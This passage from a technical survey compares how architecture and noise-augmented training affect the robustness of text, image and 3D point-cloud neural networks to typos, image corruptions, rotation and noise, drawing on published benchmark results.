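| charCNN, middle | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| charCNN, full | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
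| charCNN, wrong key | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| charCNN, natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| charCNN, full + wrong key | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| charCNN, full + wrong key + natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

meanChar's built-in invariance lets it translate scrambled French as well as clean French without training on any scrambled words. The invariance doesn't help with errors that change which letters are present, and on those meanChar scores lower than the charCNN trained on clean text. The invariance also lowers the score on clean French by 8.3 points. On clean Czech, meanChar scores only 3.7, compared with 26.0 for charCNN.

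Training charCNN on fully scrambled text worked better than building in the invariance. It scored 39.7 on that text, 5.5 points above meanChar, and lost only 3.0 points on clean text. These results complete a two-by-two comparison, because scrambled training text is the same as clean text to meanChar and so cannot change its score. The interaction is

34.3 − 39.7 − 34.3 + 1.7 = −38.0 points.

For this kind of damage, the design and the training are complete substitutes. meanChar's 32.6-point lead disappears once both models have trained on scrambled text, and it falls behind. Belinkov and Bisk also found that the filters of the charCNN trained on scrambled text had nearly equal weights across letter positions, so the ordinary encoder had learned something close to averaging.

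### What noise training covers

Training on one kind of noise sometimes helps with other kinds. The model trained on full scrambling also handles swaps and middle scrambling, which are milder versions of the same damage. But the model trained on middle scrambling scores 42.2 on that noise and only 3.4 on full scrambling, which also moves the first and last letters. Training on scrambled text did not help with wrong-key typos.

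Training on all three kinds of noise made the model robust to each of them. This model had the best average score and was never more than six points below the best model in any test condition.

Training on the same mixture cut meanChar's score on clean French from 34.3 to 3.1. I suspect this training run failed. Since meanChar can't distinguish scrambled text from clean text, adding scrambled sentences to the mixture was equivalent to adding clean ones. That should have made the task easier than training on wrong keys and natural errors alone, after which meanChar scored 31.3 on clean text. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the design.

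Natural errors were the hardest to prepare for. No charCNN trained without them scored above 18.7 on French natural errors, barely better than the 17.4 from clean training. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German errors and found that 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% were missing letters, neither of which their synthetic noise included.

The score of 36.0 after training on natural errors doesn't measure robustness to unseen errors, because the training and test misspellings came from the same list. The list averaged 2.7 errors per French word it covered. If a word has three recorded errors and occurs ten times in training, the chance that a particular error never appears is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

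Later studies disagree about whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that it does. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) still calls the question open and describes the evidence for character- and byte-level models as mixed.

### Search queries with real misspellings

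Noise training removed the specialised encoder's advantage in the scrambling experiment, but other character-based designs have kept some of theirs. Heigold and colleagues trained character-based and token-based models with the same kinds of noise to label each word's grammatical role. The character-based model held up better when the test noise differed in type from the training noise. Changing the type of noise also tended to do more harm than changing the amount.

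In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) trained BERT and CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from its characters, with and without artificially misspelled queries. They report results for all four combinations of model and training data, using the same training settings for each. The search task was to find the passage that answers a query among 8.8 million candidates.

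Each cell shows the score before and after adding misspelled queries to the training data. The first two rows use the average of 1/rank for the first correct passage, with a score of zero if that passage is not in the top ten. The last row uses nDCG@10, another measure of ranking quality. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

| Test queries | BERT | CharacterBERT | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly spelled | 0.331 → 0.334 | 0.321 → 0.326 | 0.002 |
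| Artificially misspelled | 0.143 → 0.227 | 0.162 → 0.258 | 0.012 |
| Misspelled by real users | 0.276 → 0.398 | 0.268 → 0.414 | 0.024 |

On artificial misspellings, noise training improves BERT by 0.084 and CharacterBERT by 0.096. Switching from BERT to CharacterBERT adds 0.019 without noise training and 0.031 with it. Noise training therefore helps roughly three to four times as much as switching encoders, but CharacterBERT keeps a slightly larger advantage after it. The two encoders also differ in pretraining, so some of that advantage may not come from reading characters.

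The last row shows results on a new source of errors, where artificial typos clearly helped. Unlike Belinkov and Bisk's noise, these typos included missing and extra letters, which may explain the better transfer. But the test has only 60 queries, so CharacterBERT's lead of 0.016 means little.

### Bytes and tokens under the same noise

Xue and colleagues compared two large language models, the token-based mT5 and the byte-level ByT5, on XNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. They trained both models for the task in English and tested them in many languages. They added noise either to the test data alone or to the task training data as well. The table gives accuracies calculated from the published accuracy losses. On clean text, mT5 scored 81.1 and ByT5 79.7.

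| Noise | mT5, unseen | ByT5, unseen | mT5, trained | ByT5, trained | ByT5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped letters | 62.8 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 5.5 → 0.6 |
| Repeated letters | 68.8 | 73.8 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 5.0 → 3.0 |
| All capitals | 73.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 5.0 → 4.1 |
| Random capitals | 61.9 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 78.2 | 11.9 → 22.8 |
| S P A C E D capitals | 46.7 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 71.0 | 8.6 → 21.9 |

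ByT5 outperforms the other model in every comparison. Noise training almost eliminates its lead on text with dropped letters, but nearly doubles it on random capitals and increases it to about two and a half times its size on spaced capitals. This is likely because dropped letters are lost to both models, while random capitals destroy no information but produce a huge variety of tokens. A six-letter word can be capitalized in 64 ways, many of which split into different tokens, whereas a byte-level model mainly has to learn that "a" and "A" are equivalent.

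The ByT5 and mT5 models compared each have 1.23 billion parameters, but they differ in data and compute. ByT5 was pretrained on about a quarter as much text and uses about 1.2 times as many operations per pass. Vocabulary vectors take up 42% of mT5's parameters and almost none of ByT5's, so ByT5 has more capacity in the rest of its network. Xue and colleagues also trained a smaller ByT5 with layers as wide as mT5's, but they reported only its scores on clean text. The extra text favours mT5 and the extra capacity favours ByT5, so it's hard to tell which model the differences help more.

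*MANTa* (2022) found a similar pattern with random byte errors. ByT5, the token-based T5 and a model that learns its own grouping of bytes performed about equally when they hadn't been trained on the noise. After training on it, the two byte-based models adapted well and T5 fell behind.

### A recent control for byte-level models

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with equal noise training in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*. They converted Llama 3.2, a token-based language model with 3 billion parameters, into a byte-level one. A new encoder reads the bytes and groups them into chunks, which Llama's own layers process. They then trained both versions for ten epochs on noisy examples from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

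| Test text | Token-based Llama | Byte-level Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.8 → 71.9 | 72.9 → 73.6 |
| Dropped letters | 52.0 → 59.3 | 52.3 → 58.3 |
| Repeated letters | 49.1 → 58.6 | 48.7 → 56.4 |
| All capitals | 69.1 → 64.1 | 64.8 → 67.7 |
| Random capitals | 53.8 → 57.6 | 51.8 → 56.4 |
| Spaced capitals | 46.6 → 46.6 | 48.8 → 56.1 |
| Average of the five noise types | 54.1 → 57.2 | 53.3 → 59.0 |

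After noise training, the byte-level model leads by 1.7 points on average, but the whole lead comes from spaced capitals. Without them, the token-based model averages 59.9 and the byte-level model 59.7. The token-based model is slightly better on dropped and repeated letters, the damage most like ordinary typing errors. A second byte-level version, which also writes its output in bytes, averages 56.7, below the token-based model.

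This control may understate the benefit of byte-level input. The converted model learned to place its chunk boundaries where Llama's tokeniser would, so it partly inherits the tokeniser's way of splitting text. ByT5 learned from bytes throughout its pretraining, which may be why its lead on random capitals was so much larger. Bao and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both versions and tested only on noise types from the training set. Whether a byte-level model generalises better to new noise types after equal noise training therefore remains unknown.

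In Tao and colleagues' experiments on sentence similarity, a character-level encoder called CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance when one character in ten was replaced, while three token-based encoders kept 49% to 55% after the same clean training. In a separate experiment, noise training raised the share that BERT kept from 52% to 59%. That is still well below CANINE, but CANINE had no noise training, so the experiments don't test a character-level encoder combined with noise training.

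There seems to be no published comparison of pixel-based and token-based encoders with equal noise training. All the models in Tang and colleagues' typo test were trained on clean text. At a typo rate of 40%, PIXEL's accuracy in judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 85.5% to 82.6%, while BERT's fell from 92.3% to 73.5%. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PIXEL again lost much less than BERT but didn't overtake it, falling from 62.2% to 57.8% while BERT fell from 76.2% to 58.1%. RoBERTa, a token-based model with different pretraining, beat PIXEL on both tasks at this typo rate, with 86.1% and 67.2%.

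Equal noise training would probably narrow PIXEL's advantage over BERT, but a fair test would need separate tuning for each model. On the harder task, raising PIXEL's learning rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 cut successful training runs from nine in ten to none, while BERT trained successfully every time at both rates.

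## Image classifiers: matched training and corruptions outside the training set

Most of the text studies tested models on kinds of noise that also appeared in training. Image classifier researchers share a rule against this, which comes with the ImageNet-C benchmark. Results on the benchmark show how far the benefit of training on degraded examples extends to corruptions outside the training set, and how much a new architecture adds when training is equal.

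### ImageNet-C and its rule

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. Three types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

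Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on other data and other distortions, but they discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They supply four extra corruptions for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. The rule excludes specific corruptions rather than whole types. For example, it explicitly permits training on uniform noise, although the test contains three other kinds of noise.

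The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). A model's corruption error for each corruption type is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. If the sums are 3.0 and 4.0, the corruption error is 75%. The mCE is the average over the 15 types, and lower is better. ResNet-50, the standard convolutional network in this literature, scored 76.7%. Some papers instead report the average error rate without dividing by AlexNet's, which is about 58% for ResNet-50.

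The first results came from networks trained only on clean images. ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), but corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. ResNeXt-50, a related design with nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 68.2. Architecture could therefore make a difference without training on degraded images, though newer designs didn't always lose less accuracy under corruption.

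### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single kind of distortion. The task was to sort images into 16 broad categories, such as dog and car, so guessing would score about 6%. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on.

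Robustness gained by training on one distortion hardly transferred to others. Uniform noise adds a random value to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. The problem remained even with more variety in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise. Both did well on the eight distortions they were trained on, but scored 11% to 14% on the missing one, compared with over 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise. Transfer is also narrow in three-dimensional data.

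Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a more encouraging result with plain Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with noise added to half of the images in each batch. Of the strengths they tried, a standard deviation of 0.5 worked best, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

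Since Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, Rusak and colleagues also reported results without the three noise types. On the other 12 types, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Together with the averages over all 15 types, these figures imply that accuracy on the noise types rose from about 27% to 59%. Training on noise therefore raised accuracy by about 32 points on noise and 5 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, and the three noise types accounted for about 60% of the improvement in the overall average.

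Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to noise strength, because Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Rusak and colleagues started with a trained network and kept half of the images clean, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch, and their uniform-noise images were also grey and low in contrast. Including nearly clean images in training may itself improve robustness. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), every augmentation method that sometimes left images nearly unchanged gave better overall robustness than ordinary training.

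The 2020 comparison also includes a ResNet-50 with an architectural change, a smoothing filter that reduces artefacts when the network shrinks its feature maps. Without noise training, this version scored 44.2% on the 12 other corruption types, 1.9 points above the ordinary network. Noise training raised the ordinary network's score by 4.8 points. The comparison includes no network with both the filter and noise training, so their combined effect is unknown.

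### How to measure similarity

A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues shows that a corruption isn't necessarily unseen just because no training augmentation shares its name. They trained networks on several simple augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image helped a great deal, while training on colour changes didn't help at all. Overlaid, shifted copies look much like blur, so those networks had in effect trained on the test corruption.

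To quantify this, Mintun and colleagues built a measure called minimal sample distance. It works as follows.

1. Train an image classifier with only the default augmentation, and use its last hidden layer as a feature extractor g.
2. Apply a transformation t to 100 images and average the change it makes to their features. This gives the transformation a position, f(t) = average of [g(t(x)) − g(x)].
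3. Compute this position for 100 random samples of a test corruption and average them to get the corruption's centre, c.
4. Draw 100,000 random samples a of the training augmentation and compute the position of each.
5. Take the distance from the centre to the nearest sample:

d = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − c‖.

The last step uses the distance to the nearest sample rather than to the average because a network can learn from rare examples. Suppose positions have two coordinates and a corruption lies at (4, 0). An augmentation produces (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) otherwise. Its average position is (2, 2), about 2.8 away from the corruption, even though half of the training examples contain that exact corruption. The distance to the nearest sample is zero. Mintun and colleagues tested this by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reducing the share of impulse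 noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero.

They then trained the same architecture on 512 combinations of nine simple image transformations and tested it on a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was the clearest exception, possibly because it varies widely between ordinary photographs. The architecture was fixed, so differences in the training images must account for this pattern.

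### Ten dissimilar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues next created 30 corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. The resulting set, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), includes checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. They chose severities at which a network trained with default augmentation made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they finalized the set before testing any other augmentation on it.

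The table shows plain error rates for ResNet-50. The last column gives the improvement over default training, first on ImageNet-C and then on the new set.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New set | Change in error | Improvement over default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of image edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Images redrawn in other styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 5.7 → 1.9 |
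| AugMix (blended chains of edits) | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| ANT (noise generated to confuse the classifier) | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 9.3 → 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (images altered by a distorted network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 11.5 → 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Every method beats default training on the new set, but by less than on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment keeps about 65% of its improvement, and AugMix and DeepAugment each keep just under 60%. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the new set. ANT, a more elaborate method from Rusak and colleagues, keeps about 40% of its improvement. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment come from published networks trained with different settings, so their improvements over default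 training are less exact.

Five published networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, so it isn't harder in general. A small vision transformer improved from 44.5% error to 41.1%, and ResNeSt-50, a redesigned convolutional network, improved from 44.4% to 41.6%. Their lead over the default ResNet-50 therefore grew, while the lead from special augmentation shrank. This is only a hint that architectural gains carry over better to unfamiliar corruptions, because those networks also had their own training recipes.

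Ten corruptions are also a small sample. Without the checkerboard and one type of speckled noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the default's 57.4%.

### Transformers and convolutional networks under similar training

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so its early layers compare only nearby pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to compare every patch with every other. Early studies reported that transformers were much more robust, but some compared a transformer with 86 million parameters to a ResNet-50 with 25 million and trained the two differently.

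Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes, and the models reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. They then changed ResNet-50's learning-rate schedule, optimiser and augmentation step by step to bring its training closer to that of DeiT-S.

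The transformer's advantage disappeared for adversarial attacks, which alter an image in the way most likely to make the model misclassify it. After both networks trained on attacked images, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of images correctly under a standard attack and ResNet-50 classified 32.3%. ResNet-50 also reached 40.3% once it used the same activation function as DeiT-S, a simple nonlinear step between layers. Bai and colleagues count this function as part of the transformer's recipe, but it is part of the network's structure, so a small architectural detail explained the gap.

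Training did explain the gap for a second kind of attack, which covers parts of the image with textured patches. DeiT-S initially scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained with RandAug, which applies random image edits; Mixup, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. ResNet-50 reached 48.6% when trained with the same three augmentations. It reached 49.1% with CutMix alone, probably because the pasted rectangles resemble the attack.

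On ImageNet-C, part of the advantage remained. DeiT-S had an error of 48.0. The table shows how close ResNet-50 came.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error | Gap to DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 57.9 | 9.9 |
| Optimiser, schedule and augmentation of DeiT-S | 55.6 | 7.6 |
| Same augmentation and schedule, ResNet's own optimiser | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| As above, without CutMix | 52.3 | 4.3 |

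Bai and colleagues label these figures mCE, but they seem to be unnormalised error rates. The 57.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50 is close to the 58.1% error rate that Mintun and colleagues measured and far from the normalised score of 76.7.

Better training removes 5.6 of the 9.9 points and leaves 4.3. Bai and colleagues conclude that architecture is key and that training has only subtle effects, which understates the role of training on this benchmark. Their conclusion better fits the results on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs. The best recipe there raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.2% to 6.3%, while DeiT-S reached 12.2%.

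The choice of recipe probably favoured ResNet-50, since Bai and colleagues picked its best version by its scores on the test benchmarks. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) objects that the shortened recipe, 100 passes instead of the usual 300, makes DeiT underperform. Bai and colleagues had already tested 300 passes, after which DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 42.8 to 50.3. It also led ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters, by 3.0 points. The two-by-two comparison is missing one cell because Bai and colleagues never tested a DeiT-S trained without augmentation. They expected it to overfit and lose much of its clean accuracy.

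### Convolutional networks with borrowed parts

If architecture explains the remaining gap, the next step is to find which part is responsible. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave convolutional networks three features of transformers, but not attention. These networks first cut the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, use larger filters, and have fewer activation and normalisation layers. All the networks in the table were trained with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe and needed similar amounts of computation.

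| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 51.2 |
| ResNet-DW, a variant that filters each channel separately | 79.7 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-DW with patches | 78.5 | 44.3 |
| ResNet-DW with all three changes | 79.4 | 42.3 |
| Best of four redesigned networks | 79.2 | 40.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 42.8 |

Patches alone lower ResNet-DW's error by 5.8 points but also reduce its clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The other two changes lower the error by another 2.0 points and restore most of the lost clean accuracy. All four redesigned networks scored slightly better than DeiT-S on ImageNet-C.

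Wang and colleagues chose patch sizes, filter sizes and layer positions using the same benchmarks as in their final comparison, so leads of 0.5 to 1.9 points over DeiT-S may partly reflect that selection. Selection can't explain a drop as large as the one from 51.2 to between 40.9 and 42.3. With training held equal, architecture therefore accounted for an improvement of about nine or ten points, but the improvement didn't require attention.

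### Newer recipes and models

Recent work supports this middle position. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, repeats the criticism that early claims for transformers rested on unfair comparisons. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds transformers generally more robust than convolutional networks, but adds that the best convolutional networks can be comparable. Neither repeats the 2021 matched training with current models, and no recent study seems to do so.

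Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested smaller design choices separately. They trained ResNet-50 on five image collections with either max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, or average pooling. Under Gaussian noise, test accuracy was 0.7 to 15.8 points higher with average pooling than with max pooling. Averaging k values with independent noise divides the noise variance by k, whereas taking the maximum tends to pick values that noise has pushed upwards. The study doesn't show whether this advantage would remain after training on noisy images, or whether it extends to other corruptions.

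Kim, Kawano and colleagues also tested 1,174 published models on images with added noise. They recommend larger patches for transformers because models with larger patches rise in the ranking when noise is present. In every matched pair they list, however, the model with larger patches had lower accuracy on noisy images. With one recipe, moving from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered clean accuracy from 79.2% to 74.9% and noisy accuracy from 62.2% to 58.4%. Models with larger patches lose less accuracy under noise only because their clean accuracy is lower. Wang and colleagues found a real gain from patches, but they added layers to keep computation constant.

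*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides current figures for training. Its method, S&D, compares a network's internal responses to clean and corrupted images during training, keeps the filters whose responses change least, and replaces the others with rearranged copies. The scores below are mCE values, so they aren't comparable with the plain error rates above.

| Network and training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set |
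|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe and S&D | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 53.6 | 53.1 |

The modern training recipe, with stronger augmentation and better optimisation, improves an unchanged ResNet-50 by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on the dissimilar corruptions, so the benefit of training can extend to unfamiliar corruptions. Part of the gain comes from better recognition in general, since clean accuracy also rose from 75.7% to 80.7%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows from transformers, does much better than the retrained ResNet-50 but is a much larger network.

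The S&D rows repeat the pattern that Mintun and colleagues found in 2021. The method adds 5.0 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the dissimilar set when it is used on top of the modern recipe. When it is added to a network trained with AugMix, accuracy rises 4.7 points on ImageNet-C and falls 0.6 on the dissimilar set. The method would look much better if a paper reported only the ImageNet-C results.

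The training recipe still affects robustness when training sets are larger. *Perception Encoder* (2025) tuned the training of an image-text model on a fixed collection of data, and several of the changes improved robustness significantly. It also reports that augmentation still mattered after training on billions of examples, especially for photographs of objects in unlikely settings.

### Distances instead of names

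Web-scale pretraining makes it harder to know what a model hasn't seen. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan (2024) filtered a large web collection down to natural photographs, so that drawings and other renditions were new to models trained on it. These models struggled with unfamiliar styles, as earlier models had, which suggests that much of the apparent robustness of web-trained models came from having such images in their training data.

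*LAION-C* measures how far distorted images are from the web collection LAION by comparing the average and spread of their image features. The distance is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the six distortions designed for the new benchmark, such as mosaics built from other pictures. Across 58 models, scores varied widely on these six distortions but had levelled off on ImageNet-C.

However, these distances describe whole collections, and the impulse noise experiment showed that a network can learn from a small share of similar examples. A distance of 70 means the new distortions are less typical of LAION, but LAION could still contain a few thousand similar pictures among its hundreds of millions. Searching for the nearest training images would be a stricter test.

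Experimenters who add the degradation themselves can easily apply the nearest-sample measure before any robustness test. They can draw samples from the training augmentation, compute the distance to each test corruption, and report it beside the score. This would catch overlaps that a list of names misses. For example, AugMix leaves out edits such as contrast and brightness to avoid the test corruptions, but Rusak and colleagues point out that one of its remaining edits, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks like JPEG compression.

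Distances between corruptions can also help in choosing validation data. Mintun and colleagues recommend validation corruptions that are dissimilar to the test corruptions. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to meet this condition. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) follows part of this advice by reporting results on both the original corruptions and the dissimilar ones, for three convolutional networks and a transformer.

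Any such distance depends on the features used to compute it. Mintun and colleagues' measure places impulse noise far from a similar speckled noise, perhaps because one adds bright pixels and the other dark ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) names DreamSim, which learned from human judgements of similarity, as the leading learned measure of perceptual distance. Mintun and colleagues computed distances with two different feature extractors, which takes little compute and can show whether a corruption is far away in general or only in one network's features.

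## Point clouds: ten architectures with an augmentation-only control

Chowdhury and colleagues trained ten architectures for classifying 3D point clouds in three ways: with an ordinary recipe, with a loss that compares clean and degraded copies of each object, and with the degraded copies but without that loss. The third is a control that most multimodal papers lack. Five of the ten architectures also have a structure that protects them against rotation, one kind of degradation, so the study compares an architectural remedy with a training remedy for the same problem. The classifiers take only one kind of input, so they can't show which fusion rule copes best with a bad sensor.

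### Building rotation invariance into a network

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, each with three coordinates. LiDAR and depth cameras produce point clouds by measuring distances to surfaces, and researchers also sample them from computer-aided design (CAD) models. PointNet, an early network for point clouds, applies the same small network to every point and keeps the largest value of each feature across all points, so the order of the points doesn't affect the output.

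Turning a chair on its side changes its coordinates but not its category. A network f is rotation-invariant if f(XR) = f(X) for every point cloud X and every rotation matrix R. One way to achieve this is to give the network only distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change. Zhang, Hua and Yeung (2022), in *RIConv++*, measured the angles from a local reference axis, a direction computed from nearby points that is usually close to perpendicular to the surface. Deng, Litany and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Neurons*, instead replaced each number inside the network with a 3D vector. These vectors turn with the object, a property called equivariance. Multiplying two sets of them then cancels the rotation:

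(VR)(TR)ᵀ = VRRᵀTᵀ = VTᵀ.

The training remedy is to rotate the training examples. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) says that what a network learns this way is only approximate and may fail on unfamiliar data, but that the approach can be very effective, for instance in AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures.

Zhang and colleagues' results for RIConv++ and a standard network, DGCNN, form a two-by-two comparison. The task was to classify freely rotated objects from ModelNet40, a collection of CAD models in 40 categories. When the training objects had turned only about the vertical axis, DGCNN scored 20.6% and RIConv++ 91.2%. When the training objects had turned freely too, DGCNN scored 81.1% and RIConv++ still scored 91.2%. The interaction is

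91.2 − 81.1 − 91.2 + 20.6 = −60.5 points.

Training on rotated data thus provides most of the benefit of the design, just as training on scrambled text provided most of the benefit of the encoder that averages letters. Here, however, the design still leads by 10.1 points.

A lead of a few percentage points on ModelNet40 can easily come from the training and evaluation procedure. Goyal, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline*, raised the accuracy of an older network, PointNet++, from 90.0% to 93.3% without changing its architecture, just by using a later network's procedure, which included choosing the checkpoint on test data.

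### Steady under rotation, fragile under noise

Chowdhury and colleagues trained all ten architectures with the same recipe. Five are standard designs, three are rotation-invariant (RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv), and two are vector-neuron versions of PointNet and DGCNN. They used five datasets, two of CAD models and three of scanned products, rooms and buildings.

The main measure is the drift of an object's embedding, the list of features that the final classifier uses. For noise, drift is how much the cosine similarity between the noisy and clean embeddings drops as the noise goes from mild to strong. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A drift of zero means that stronger noise moves the embedding no further from the clean one.

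After ordinary training, the invariant and equivariant designs had almost no drift when objects turned about the vertical axis. On ModelNet40, their drift was at most 0.002, compared with 0.02 to 0.26 for the standard designs. Under noise, the three rotation-invariant designs were among the most fragile in four of the five collections. On ModelNet40, RIConv++ had a noise drift of 0.537, compared with 0.105 for DGCNN. *RobustPointSet* (Taghanaki, Luo and colleagues, 2020) had reported a similar pattern for an older invariant network, SPHNet, which scored 79% on both upright and rotated objects but 7% on noisy ones.

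The local reference axes are a plausible cause. The strongest noise in the benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.05, for objects scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. If 1,024 points covered that sphere evenly, neighbours would be about 0.11 apart. Moving one of them 0.05 sideways would turn the line between them by about 24 degrees and change every angle measured from that line.

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the same effect in the standard networks by first rotating each test object into a frame computed from its own shape. This lowered average accuracy from 91.3% to 73.7% on clean objects and from 68.3% to 52.7% under the strongest noise. They attribute the drop under noise to noise disturbing the frame. But noise lowered accuracy by 23 points without the frame and 21 with it, so the experiment gives no evidence that the frame makes these networks more fragile. PointNet++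 was also about as fragile as the invariant designs, although it has no built-in invariance.

### A loss that ties degraded copies to the clean one

The intervention leaves each architecture unchanged and adds a term to its training loss. For objects x with labels y, the new loss is

L = CE(f(x), y) + λ Σₖ [1 − cos(z(x), z(Tₖ(x)))].

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, z is the embedding, and λ is 0.5. The three transformations Tₖ rotate the object randomly, add Gaussian noise, or remove the points hidden from a random camera position. If the three transformed copies have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the original, the extra loss is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.35. The extra loss is zero when all three copies have the same embedding as the original.

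The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 objects before and after adding the new loss. The control isn't strictly clean, because the ordinary training recipe already rotated objects by up to about 80 degrees around the vertical axis.

| Architecture | Strongest noise | Turned by 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 72 → 84 | 61 → 71 |
| PointNet++ | 50 → 72 | 77 → 80 |
| DGCNN | 85 → 81 | 65 → 70 |
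| PointMLP | 58 → 85 | 87 → 90 |
| PointTransformer | 73 → 85 | 79 → 83 |
| RIConv | 44 → 82 | 90 → 91 |
| RIConv++ | 30 → 83 | 92 → 94 |
| RISurConv | 37 → 43 | 86 → 73 |
| VN-PointNet | 52 → 74 | 85 → 87 |
| VN-DGCNN | 70 → 72 | 86 → 84 |

Training with noise almost eliminated the noise penalty for RIConv and RIConv++. DGCNN led RIConv++ by 54 points before this training and trailed it by about 2 afterwards, an interaction of roughly 56 points. However, the networks were tested on the same kind and strength of noise they had trained on, so the recovery doesn't show how they would handle unfamiliar damage.

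### Tests on corruptions from another source

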